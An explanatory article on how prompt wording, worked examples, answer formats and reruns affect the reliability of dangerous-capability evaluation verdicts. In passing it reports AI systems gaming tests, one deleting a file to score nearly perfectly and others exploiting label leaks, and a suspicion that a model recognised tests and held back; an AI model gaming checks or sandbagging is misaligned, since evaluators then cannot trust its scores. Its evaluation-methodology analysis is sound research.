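# How many prompts, worked examples and answer formats a dangerous-capability evaluation needs to be reliable

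## What is a dangerous-capability verdict, and what would make it unreliable?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. AI companies run these tests before they release a new model, and outside groups run others. The tests mainly cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to carry out long stretches of work alone. Evaluators compare the results with a threshold, a level of ability at which the company has said it will take stronger precautions. Their conclusion, called the verdict, is usually that the model is above or below the threshold.

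CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, defines a skill as dangerous only if it weakens a real obstacle between some actor and some harm. A high score on a hard test therefore does not by itself make a model dangerous. For example, a model may be able to explain uranium enrichment to a user who still has no centrifuge. Evaluators therefore look for tasks closely related to the obstacles.

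OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, includes a biology test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, planted errors in them, and wrote three questions about each, 156 in all. The model has to work out what went wrong. In ExploitBench, a cyber test, the model gets the source code for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and has to turn each flaw into a working attack. For autonomy, the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the tasks OpenAI set for a later pair of models, such as finding out from code and logs why a research experiment had failed. Anthropic judges chemistry together with biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as above its CB-1 threshold, which concerns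 existing weapons, and below CB-2, which concerns new ones.

### From a score to a verdict

A threshold should be derived from the decision it will inform. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official who must decide whether to permit a model's deployment and is worried about software developers who work at critical infrastructure sites and have no security training. These developers can already program and know the site, so the evaluation doesn't need to test those skills. They lack a way to move from one machine to others on the network and do damage there, so that is the capability to measure. One possible threshold is code that succeeds at this 10% of the time. Gekker and colleagues want experts to settle the threshold while they design the test, because a dispute after the scores are in does far more harm.

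Published thresholds come from different sources. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tested 12 experts and set the threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. In another test, the model predicts how well variants of a virus shell will package, and its score is the correlation between its ranking of the variants and the laboratory's. OpenAI set that threshold at 0.600 on expert advice, and Astra scored 0.528. For three newer biology tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts, and it says it found the thresholds difficult to set.

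OpenAI calls these numbers indicative, and no formula turns them into a verdict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the cyber verdict on Astra rested on benchmark scores and expert-led trials, in which the model escaped a browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Such judgement gives some protection against a fluke in a single score, but outsiders can't tell what would have changed the outcome. Anthropic decided in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 stays below CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have reversed it.

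A verdict can change how a company develops and releases a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety policy, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened its safeguards, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers. In November GPT-6.2 received the same verdict and the company tightened its restrictions again. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that this hampers some legitimate research into vulnerabilities. If evaluators miss a dangerous capability, the company may release a model it should have held back. Gekker and colleagues point out that a false alarm deprives people of the model and may also lead them to stop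 trusting the evaluation by the time a real danger turns up.

### The choices around one item

Here is a question that nobody could misuse:

> A baker stirs dry yeast into water at 90 °C, adds flour and salt, and leaves the dough in a warm kitchen for two hours. It does not rise. What is the most likely cause?
> (A) The salt fed the yeast too fast. (B) The water killed the yeast. (C) The kitchen was too warm for gluten to form. (D) Dough needs longer than two hours to start rising.

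The bread question is structured roughly like a laboratory troubleshooting question. Each such question or task is called an *item*. Before a model can answer it, the evaluator has to make several decisions unrelated to bread.

The evaluator chooses the *wording* of the instructions around the item, such as "Choose the best answer" or "You are an experienced baker. Read the question carefully and reply with one letter." Neither changes the question itself. The evaluator may also put a few solved items, called *worked examples*, before the item to show the model what a good answer looks like. One selection of worked examples in one order is an *example set*. With 20 solved kitchen questions and room for three, the evaluator has 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 example sets to choose from.

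The *answer format* is the form that the answer must take and the way the evaluator scores it. With four lettered options, blind guessing scores 25%. The evaluator could instead let the model select several options, or drop the options and have a grader mark a free answer. Real evaluations use all of these formats. For example, the biology tests in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) include one open-ended set and one multi-select set. Scoring rules can also matter a lot. On TroubleshootingBench, a dangerous-capability evaluation, Astra's score rises 15 points, from 48.44% to 63.46%, when OpenAI adjusts for questions that the model refused, although the model itself is unchanged. Both scores are above the threshold.

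Finally, a language model picks its words partly by chance, so it may answer a question with B three times and D the fourth. One attempt under fixed conditions is a *run*. The evaluator chooses how many runs to make and how to combine them, for example by averaging. ExploitBench instead gives the model five attempts at each flaw and awards full credit if any attempt ends in full execution of the attacker's code.

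An evaluator can combine ten wordings, 6,840 example sets and three formats into 205,200 different prompts for the one question about dough, but an evaluator who uses a single prompt tests only one of them.

### Reliability and validity

A verdict is *reliable* if evaluators would reach it again with a new set of prompts, worked examples and answer formats drawn from the same range of reasonable options. This is separate from *validity*, which is whether the test measures the danger at all.

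ExploitBench shows that a consistent score may not measure the intended capability. Astra scored 100% on it, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the benchmark's old software flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI found another leak in a test that required the model to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target. Evaluators had not told the model how many would bind, but some interim versions inferred the number from a software label containing "single_true". Gekker and colleagues describe a system that had to reproduce a file's contents. It deleted the file, submitted an empty answer and earned a nearly perfect score. Testing more wordings of the instructions would not fix any of these problems.

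A score can also be invalid because it understates what the model can do. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of its biology tests as tests and held back, though he says this is only his best reading of mixed results. If he is right, the scores might be consistent across prompt wordings and still be too low.

Reliability does not make a verdict correct, but without it, the evaluator's choice of prompt may have decided the verdict, regardless of what the model can do.

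### Variance and standard error

*Variance* measures how scattered a set of results is. It is the average of the squared distances between each result and the set's average. The *standard error* of an average, which is calculated from the variance, is the typical distance between the average an evaluator obtained and the one that endless repetition would give. If the model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, and the items are independent draws from a larger stock of questions, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

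The standard error of Astra's 48.44% on 156 questions is 4 points. It may be somewhat larger, since the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure. The threshold is 12 points away, so chance variation in the questions probably did not decide the result. Chance has a larger effect on smaller tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which is based on 21 unpublished experimental results. A test of 21 right-or-wrong items would have a standard error of about 11 points at a score of 50%.

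A standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the evaluation were repeated with some part of it changed. The formula above is for repetition with new questions but the same wording, example set and format.

### Two wordings, two verdicts

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 items, and the threshold is 62% correct. Under wording A, the model answers 116 items correctly (58%), so the verdict is "below". A colleague gives the same model the same items under wording B, and it answers 132 correctly (66%), so the verdict is "above". Neither evaluator made a mistake, but whether the company restricts the model depends on which of them ran the test.

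The standard error of the 58% is 3.5 points, so a careful evaluator using wording A would correctly warn that a different 200 questions might have put the model over the threshold. But the choice of questions cannot explain the gap between the two evaluators, because both used the same ones. A longer test would not remove the gap either. With 2,000 similar questions, the standard error would fall to 1.1 points, but the score under wording A would stay near 58%.

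Suppose the first evaluator doubts the result and reruns the test. Under wording A, the model always gets 100 of the 200 items right, always gets 68 wrong, and gets the other 32 right half the time. Its average will be 100 + 16 = 116 items, or 58%, and chance will move a typical run by about 1.4 points. Ten runs might give scores such as 58, 59, 57 and 58, and their average has a standard error of less than half a point. The evaluator can now report with great confidence that the model scores 58% and is below the threshold, but the reruns support this only for these items under wording A.

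A line of algebra shows why more reruns can't help. Write the score of one run as

S = m + w + e

where *m* is the model's average over all reasonable wordings, *w* is the shift that comes with the wording in use, and *e* is the chance element of that run. Averaging over *R* runs divides the variance of *e* by *R*, so with enough runs it all but disappears. But *w* is the same in every run. It passes into the average whole, and it never shows up as scatter, because scatter consists of differences between runs and all the runs share it. A thousand reruns would return 58% with a tiny margin of error.

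*w* can vary only if the evaluation uses at least two wordings. Testing two wordings can show that there is a problem, but it doesn't settle it. The average of 58 and 66 is 62, exactly on the threshold, and we can't tell where a third wording would fall. Statisticians call each condition that could have been different a *facet*, and they can estimate how much each facet contributes to the variance.

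Giving the verdict "above" because the model has shown it can score 66% changes the rule from the score on a single prompt to the best score on any prompt. That verdict may be right, but it depends on how many prompts the evaluators try.

Reruns can also show that a model's behavior has changed over time. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports on a set of 542 biology prompts that the nonprofit now gives to many models at regular intervals. One Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts at first and about 57% in early November. BioTIER measures refusals rather than capability, but a capability score could also change between dates if the developer altered the system.

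All of this matters more the closer a score is to the threshold. On one DNA-design test, which OpenAI has since retired, Astra beat a standard design method in 11.27% of cases, and the threshold was 90%. Rewording the prompt is very unlikely to close that gap. The virus-shell score was closer, at 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and we can't tell from a single score how far another prompt would have moved it.

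### The call for a science of evals

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, raised this worry about safety evaluations early, in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (January 2024). It observed that companies had begun to tie their safety policies to evaluations and that laws might do the same. A company told not to deploy a model stands to lose money and may fight the decision in court, and Apollo doubted that existing evaluations would survive such scrutiny.

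Apollo's main evidence was sensitivity to prompts. It cited a report from Anthropic that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could shift accuracy by about five points. The studies Apollo drew on concerned general language-model benchmarks, so they gave reason to suspect that dangerous-capability evaluations have the same weakness but did not show it. Apollo wrote that an evaluation with one prompt and no paraphrases has "minimal coverage" of the inputs a model might receive.

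The post divides the work into two questions, whether evaluators are measuring the right quantity and how far anyone can trust the results. These correspond closely to validity and reliability. Apollo wanted evaluators to be able to state, under explicit assumptions, how likely a result would be by chance if the model were really within the permitted threshold. It compared the field to aviation in the early twentieth century, when pioneers were mostly trying to get planes to fly at all. It presented the post as a call for action and did not offer a worked-out method.

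Gekker and colleagues raised the matter again a year later for cyber evaluations, where code style or a little irrelevant information can change a model's success rate. Evaluators have little time to check for such effects. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access to that model on October 26, 2026 and delivered its preliminary findings on October 30. With only four days, testing each extra wording means leaving out some other test.

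## What do published evaluations vary, and what do they report?

Meta and Amazon have published reports detailed enough for a reader to count much of what the evaluators varied. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a fairly small model that writes and reasons about code. Meta compared it with three other open models, concluded that it adds no frontier risk beyond what already exists, and released it for anyone to download. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) tested Amazon's most capable model at the time and judged it safe to release.

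All the tests in the table are dangerous-capability evaluations. WMDP is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. MBCT, HPCT and VCT cover practical work in molecular biology, with human pathogens and in virology, respectively. In ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, the model looks for mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a program or machine to recover a hidden string of text.

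The wordings column counts system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the question. "Not stated" means the report's description of the test doesn't give the information.

| Test | Items | Wordings | Example sets | Answer format | Runs per item | Interval covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: WMDP-Cyber | not stated | 1 | not stated | multiple choice | not stated | not stated |
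| Meta: WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | 1 | not stated | multiple choice | 1 | questions and runs |
| Meta: MBCT | 200 | 1 (6 tried) | not stated | multiple choice, several correct | 4 | questions and runs |
| Meta: HPCT | 100 | 1 (6 tried) | not stated | multiple choice, several correct | 7 | questions and runs |
| Meta: VCT, text only | 101 | 1 (6 tried) | not stated | multiple choice, several correct | at least 7 | questions and runs |
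| Meta: ProtocolQA | 82 | 1 (6 tried) | not stated | multiple choice | at least 8 | questions and runs |
| Meta: Cybench | 40 | 1 | not stated | hidden string | 10, any success counts | no interval |
| Meta: Hack the Box | 10 | 1 | not stated | machine compromised | 10, any success counts | no interval |
| Meta: native code exploitation | 12 | 1 | not stated | working attack | 10, any success counts | no interval |
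| Amazon: WMDP-Bio | 1,273 | not stated | not stated | multiple choice | not stated | no interval |
| Amazon: WMDP-Chem | 408 | not stated | not stated | multiple choice | not stated | no interval |
| Amazon: ProtocolQA | 108 | not stated | not stated | multiple choice | not stated | no interval |
| Amazon: BioLP-Bench | 800 | not stated | not stated | free text, graded by a model | not stated | no interval |
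| Amazon: capture-the-flag | 40 | not stated | not stated | hidden string | 1 | no interval |

The example-set column has the fewest entries. Perhaps neither company put worked examples before its questions, but anyone repeating the tests would have to guess whether they did.

Meta comes closest to comparing answer formats, using its own private test on laboratory work with biological agents. Its model scored 69.5% on 200 questions with one correct option and 28.7% on 100 questions with several correct options. The two sets differ in size and perhaps in difficulty, so we can't attribute the whole 41-point gap to format. Meta also found that its model sometimes gave multiple-choice answers in the wrong form, so it used a second language model to extract the answers before scoring.

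### Six prompts for one model

Meta tried six system prompt settings on four of its biology tests. One was the model's default prompt, which tells it to reason before it answers, and another was no system prompt. A third told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. The other three told it to act as a panel of three experts, a biologist helping a colleague, or a virologist who plans first. Meta describes the differences as small. The model did best overall with no system prompt, so Meta used that setting for its published scores.

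Here are the results on the three tests for which Meta also gives a human expert score in figures. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Lowest of six prompts | Highest of six prompts | Published score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 28.8 | 32.3 | 32.7 ± 5.8 | 33.0 |
| VCT | 20.2 | 24.0 | 23.8 ± 6.2 | 22.0 |
| HPCT | 28.9 | 34.0 | 31.2 ± 7.8 | 31.0 |

On VCT and HPCT, the model scores above or below the experts depending on the prompt, so a company that used expert performance as its threshold could have reached either verdict. Meta's verdict is less sensitive to the prompt because it compares the model with those people can already download. The strongest of the other open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored 40.7% on VCT and 48.1% on HPCT, and Meta's model doesn't come close to those scores with any of the six prompts.

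Meta gives no intervals for this comparison, so some of the movement may be chance. But the same three prompts (no prompt, the deep breath and the helpful biologist) were the top three on all four tests. If prompts made no difference and the tests were independent, that would happen about once in 8,000 tries. So the choice of prompt probably does affect scores, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

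A prompt written to change the model's behaviour can shift a score much more. On a test of honesty, which measures a propensity rather than a dangerous capability, Meta raised the score by 12 or 13 points with a prompt that told the model to state its true knowledge and to debate any conflict in its instructions. That prompt changes what the evaluator is asking for, so it is more than a rewording of the same test.

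### What the intervals cover

Suppose a model answers question *i* correctly with probability *p*ᵢ, and the evaluator puts *n* questions to it *R* times each. If both the questions and the runs could have been different, the variance of the average score is

σ²ᵢ/*n* + *v*/(*nR*)

where σ²ᵢ is the variance of the *p*ᵢ across questions, and *v* is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), the chance element in a single answer. Only the second term gets smaller when the evaluator adds runs.

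Meta's intervals for biology, chemistry and honesty cover uncertainty from both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. Meta calculates them with a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data. Each round draws as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats, then draws runs for each of those questions in the same way and averages the scores. The spread of the averages over 1,000 rounds gives the interval. Meta points out that the interval combines the two sources of uncertainty, so a reader can't tell from it alone whether more questions or more runs would help.

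Meta ran its text-only biology and chemistry tests enough times to collect at least 625 answers on each, which took one run of WMDP-Bio and seven of HPCT. Repeating a question reduces the margin of error less than adding a new question does. If the 700 answers on HPCT had come from 700 different questions, the margin would have been about ±3.4 points, less than half the ±7.8 that Meta reports.

Other intervals cover only the variation between reruns of the same questions, which is the second term of the formula. OpenAI warned in its 2025 system card for GPT-5 that resampling a model's attempts at each problem can make the interval too tight. In an extreme case, a model might get 10 of a test's 20 questions right on every attempt and the other 10 wrong on every attempt. Resampling those attempts would always give a score of 50%, so the interval would have no width, even though the standard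 error from the choice of questions is 11 percentage points.

Amazon reports its scores without confidence intervals. Krishna and colleagues call Nova Premier's gains over its predecessor on the two WMDP tests, 2 points in biology and 3 in chemistry, "modest but reliable". If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard errors of those differences are about 1.5 and 3.3 points, so neither gain is clearly larger than chance. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might give smaller standard errors, but Amazon doesn't publish the data needed for one. The 14-point gain on ProtocolQA, from 34% to 48%, is less likely to be due to chance.

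Amazon also based its verdict on work by a contractor, Nemesys Insights, which put 120 biology prompts to the model, with three experts scoring each response. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold, but it described its analysis as limited and exploratory.

Meta also reports no confidence intervals for its cyber challenges. Its model solved 10 of the 40 Cybench challenges, and the other three models solved 7, 10 and 11. The standard error of 10 out of 40 is about 7 percentage points, or nearly three challenges, so the ranking could easily change on another set. Meta counts a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, because real attackers can try more than once. That is sensible, but the result still depends on luck, since a challenge that the model solves on one attempt in 20 has a 40% chance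 of counting as solved. None of the four models fully compromised any of the ten Hack the Box machines. A model that could break into a quarter of all such machines would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time if they were chosen at random.

None of these intervals accounts for variation from prompt wording, an omission that matters more on a longer test. The six prompts' scores on HPCT, a short test, have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and including that variation widens Meta's interval only from ±7.8 to about ±8.6. If wording moved scores by the same amount on WMDP-Bio, which has 1,273 questions, Meta's interval for a single prompt would widen from ±2.3 to about ±4.2. These figures are rough, and the 1.8 includes some random variation between runs.

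### What the guidance asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, drawn up after consulting 23 experts. The criteria concern only how much a company discloses, so a badly designed evaluation can receive full marks if the report describes it fully.

A company must state the number of items and the answer format. These details matter because companies change tests while keeping their names. Amazon's version of ProtocolQA has 108 questions and Meta's has 82, and McCaslin and colleagues note that OpenAI turned the same test into open-ended questions for its o3 model. A company must also describe how it prompted the model, and for full credit it should explain how it designed the prompts and give examples where possible. Partial credit for reporting uncertainty requires an interval or a standard error,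 and full credit also requires the number of runs.

STREAM also asks companies to report results under different testing conditions, such as other tools or safeguards, or to state that they tried none. A company that tried none can still get full credit if it explains why. STREAM sets no minimum number of wordings or runs.

To illustrate good reporting, McCaslin and colleagues invented a model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard error is 8.2/√10 = 2.6 points, which gives ±5.1 points, almost exactly the reported interval. The interval therefore seems to cover only the variation between reruns. The best run reached 68.8% because its prompt had a slightly more academic framing. This would be a 21-point effect of wording, but McCaslin and colleagues treat it as an outlier.

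NIST, the US federal standards agency, opened a draft called AI 800-2 for comment in January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers language-model tests in general. According to Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, it recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and making claims no broader than the benchmark supports. Another document, AI 800-3, presents a statistical model that NIST says often measures uncertainty more precisely.

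Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the parts of the draft that bear on prompts and runs. The draft counts two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of items. It acknowledges that the analysis may leave out prompt format, although changing the format can shift results at random or in one direction. It treats the number of runs as a setting to balance against cost. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they want evaluators to rephrase prompts without changing their meaning. Their own research on 14 models uses five runs per task, but it covers general agent tests rather than dangerous capabilities. They don't argue that five runs are enough, and they don't say how many rephrasings to use.

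The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) is written for outside evaluators who run existing tests, and it does not cover agents or the interpretation of results. It still cites the NIST draft rather than a final version.

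The network recommends that an evaluator try things out by hand on two to five of the items, use 70–80% to tune the prompts and other settings, and keep 20–30% for the final score. The reason for the split is that an evaluator who picks the best prompt and reports its score on the same questions will tend to overstate it. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same point in its elicitation protocol, and the network calls reusing the questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in the field. Meta appears to have made this mistake in a mild form, since it compared its six prompts on tests whose scores it then published.

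But a strict split makes the final score less precise. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, so 20–30% would leave between 31 and 47 for the final score. At a score near 50%, the standard error would rise from 4 points to between 7 and 9, and Astra's 12-point lead over the threshold would look much less secure. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep most of them for the final score. Dangerous-capability tests rarely have that many, and of the 14 tests in the table, only WMDP-Bio, which appears twice, is known to have more than 1,000.

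The network leaves all other numbers to the evaluator. It recommends several runs per item without saying how many, and warns that answers can vary even with the randomness setting at zero. It suggests choosing the number of items with a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect a given difference. It encourages evaluators to revise their prompts and record every revision, but doesn't suggest how many wordings to try or how many should count towards the final score. It also doesn't say what evaluators with little money should do first.

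## How far do scores move when the wording or the worked examples change?

To decide how many wordings to test, an evaluator needs to know roughly how much the wording affects scores. Across Meta's six system prompts, scores on three dangerous-capability tests in biology varied by 3.5 to 5.1 points. The larger experiments on wording and worked examples use other tests, mostly of general knowledge, mathematics and language, and often smaller or older models than those that companies now worry about. They show roughly what can happen, but we can't apply their numbers directly to a biology or cyber test.

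### Punctuation and spacing in older models

The most striking numbers come from changes to layout. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of rules that generates many layouts for the same prompt. One layout might put "Passage:" before a text and "Answer:" after it, while another uses capital letters, a different separator or a line break. The task, the worked examples and their order stay the same.

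For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, Sclar and colleagues tried ten random prompt layouts and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76, with LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. Gaps remained with larger models, more worked examples and extra training to follow instructions.

The 76-point gap is an extreme case. Ten draws from a bell-shaped distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so a gap of 7.5 points across ten layouts corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 2.4 points. That is not far from the 1.8 points between Meta's six prompts on HPCT, its test on human pathogens. The gap also grows with the number of layouts, because more tries turn up more extreme scores. For GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the same period, Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts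 and found a median gap of 6.4 points, which would mean a standard deviation of only about one point. A gap between the best and worst layouts is therefore hard to interpret unless the number of layouts is also given.

Changing the layout could also reverse which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so two evaluators using different layouts could have reported opposite findings.

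### Typos, padding and paraphrases in newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests in four ways: they introduced typos and stray spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or line breaks, added context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and had another model paraphrase the question. Human annotators and a model judge checked samples of the altered questions, and 99.8% of these kept all the information needed to answer them.

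The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the clean prompt to the worst alteration of each kind. Each figure is an average over the six tests, with no worked examples in the prompts.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
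| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that commercial frontier models are about as sensitive as open ones. The table supports this for typos but not for padding, which lowers the smallest model's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than two.

Evaluators can proofread, so the typo column is better evidence of how a model will cope with hurried users than of how far a capability score depends on the evaluator. Paraphrasing is closer to a choice evaluators make, and its effect differs a great deal between models. Claude Opus 4.5's score hardly changed, while GPT-5's fell by nearly six points. But the paraphrases changed the questions themselves, whereas evaluators usually vary only the instructions around them. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, wrote the paraphrases. Romanou and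 colleagues suggest that a model's rewriting may standardise the language and make questions easier, so human paraphrases could lower scores more.

Some of each drop is probably due to chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, and the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the clean score even when the alterations have no effect. They also found that a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Chance inflates that figure too, because two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places.

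*Brittlebench* also attributes up to half of the variance in a model's performance to the alterations. This figure concerns whether individual answers are right or wrong, so it doesn't show how far the total score moves. If a new wording on a 200-question test turns ten wrong answers into right ones and ten right answers into wrong ones, a tenth of the answers change but the score stays the same. A new wording threatens the verdict when it pushes many answers in the same direction.

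The effects of alterations can also add up. Romanou and colleagues applied two alterations in turn when testing Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Accuracy fell by up to about 45%, and the order of the alterations also affected the result. Testing one alteration at a time would miss these combined effects.

### How much comes from vague instructions

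Many studies of prompt sensitivity took their prompts from the 2020 GPT-3 paper. Such a prompt might consist of a film review and the word "Sentiment:", with no instruction or list of allowed answers. A model may respond erratically simply because the prompt doesn't make the task clear.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, compared ten minimal prompts of this kind with ten that state the task and the possible answers. They tested three small Llama models, each with and without instruction training, on film reviews, news topics and MMLU. The effect was largest on MMLU. The results below show the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B's average MMLU accuracy over each set of ten prompts, with the standard deviation between prompts in brackets.

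| Prompts | No worked examples | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 51.2 (20.7) | 66.7 (2.4) |
| With instructions | 68.9 (0.7) | 69.4 (0.2) |

Stating the task cuts the standard deviation from 20.7 points to 0.7. Worked examples also show the model what to do, so they have much of the same effect. The effect of wording therefore depends on whether the prompt contains examples, and an evaluator who measures it without examples can't assume it will be the same with them.

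These scores come from comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D. When the model had to write its answer out, it scored 39.2% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points. Adding the markers that normally separate the user's part of a conversation from the model's raised the score to 68.6% and reduced the standard deviation to 1.8 points. A model's ordinary chat interface adds those markers automatically, so evaluators who use it should avoid some of the large swings seen in older studies.

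The research also suggests why a vague prompt lowers the score. Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that the middle layers usually held enough information to solve the task, even under minimal prompts. The failures arose in the last layers, where the model turns that information into output. A model can therefore have a capability and still score low on a vague prompt. Underestimating a capability is the more dangerous error when an evaluation concludes that the model is "below the threshold".

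Clear instructions didn't always help. On the news task, Pecher and colleagues found that instructions often lowered accuracy and increased the spread of scores when the score came from answer probabilities. When the instruction-trained LLaMA-3.2-3B wrote out its answers to the same task, scores across the ten prompts with instructions still had a standard deviation of 11.5 points. Romanou and colleagues told their models to reply with an answer letter and still measured clear drops in scores. Vague prompts explain a large part of the sensitivity in small Llama models, but an evaluator can't assume that a well-written prompt removes all of it.

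### Models that reason before they answer

Most models that now come near a danger threshold write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This might make them less sensitive to wording, because they can restate an oddly phrased question in their own terms.

The one direct comparison gives limited support to the idea that step-by-step reasoning makes scores less sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step on questions with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Reasoning raised accuracy overall, but the alterations still lowered it by 2.38 points, compared with 2.79 points without reasoning. The alterations also made the reasoning worse, according to a model judge. These questions contained damaged text, and a model may handle a clean rewording better.

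Smaller checks suggest that scores change little when the prompt is reworded. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), five paraphrases of the system prompt changed a small reasoning-trained model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems "only modestly". *ReasonIF* (2025), a study of whether models obey instructions about how to reason, compared two prompts on three reasoning models and found no significant difference. It concludes that such models are largely insensitive to wording, but two prompts are limited evidence for such a general claim. Neither check used a model near the frontier.

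None of these studies tests a current frontier model at full reasoning effort under many wordings, so they don't show how much its scores would move. The effect may be well under the 2.4 points that Sclar's results on older models suggest, but it could be larger on a specialised test with ambiguous instructions. Evaluators who need the figure will have to measure it on their own test.

Some participants in a five-day training project in 2026 varied the prompts in alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to generate 26 variations of prompts about honesty, persuasion and flattery, and gave these to 14 models, including recent frontier models. The data were very noisy. The same model often responded differently to the same prompt, and effects in one evaluation did not carry over to the others. Results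 were not consistently steadier with more capable models or milder variations.

The only well-supported pattern was that models flattered the user more when a prompt framed the situation as hypothetical, with the weaker models changing most. But 26 variations and three evaluations gave 78 averages, and about four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. The project also used just two or three base prompts per evaluation, with four runs of each variation. Still, in the flattery test, variations changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the original prompt did. That makes an effect of wording likely, though we can't tell from this project how large it is or which variations cause it.

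### How many worked examples

The evaluator also has to decide how many worked examples to give, which ones, and in what order. The number is a condition the evaluator can report, so a score obtained with five examples only has to hold for tests with five examples. The selection and order are more like a random draw. An evaluator who took three solved questions from a pool of 20 could just as well have taken three others, and would want the verdict to be the same.

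Studies don't always separate the effect of wording from the effects of worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of language models, compares a plain prompt with one that moves the instruction, one that adds three worked examples and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The overall spread in scores across such prompts would combine all three effects.

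Worked examples seem to have lost most of their value for mathematics. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested open models of many sizes on school problems and harder competition-style ones. Examples at first appeared to help on the school problems because the scoring program took the last number in the reply as the answer, even though the prompt had told the model to put its answer in a box. The examples led models to finish in a form that the program could score correctly. Once Cheng and colleagues corrected the program, the prompt without examples did best.

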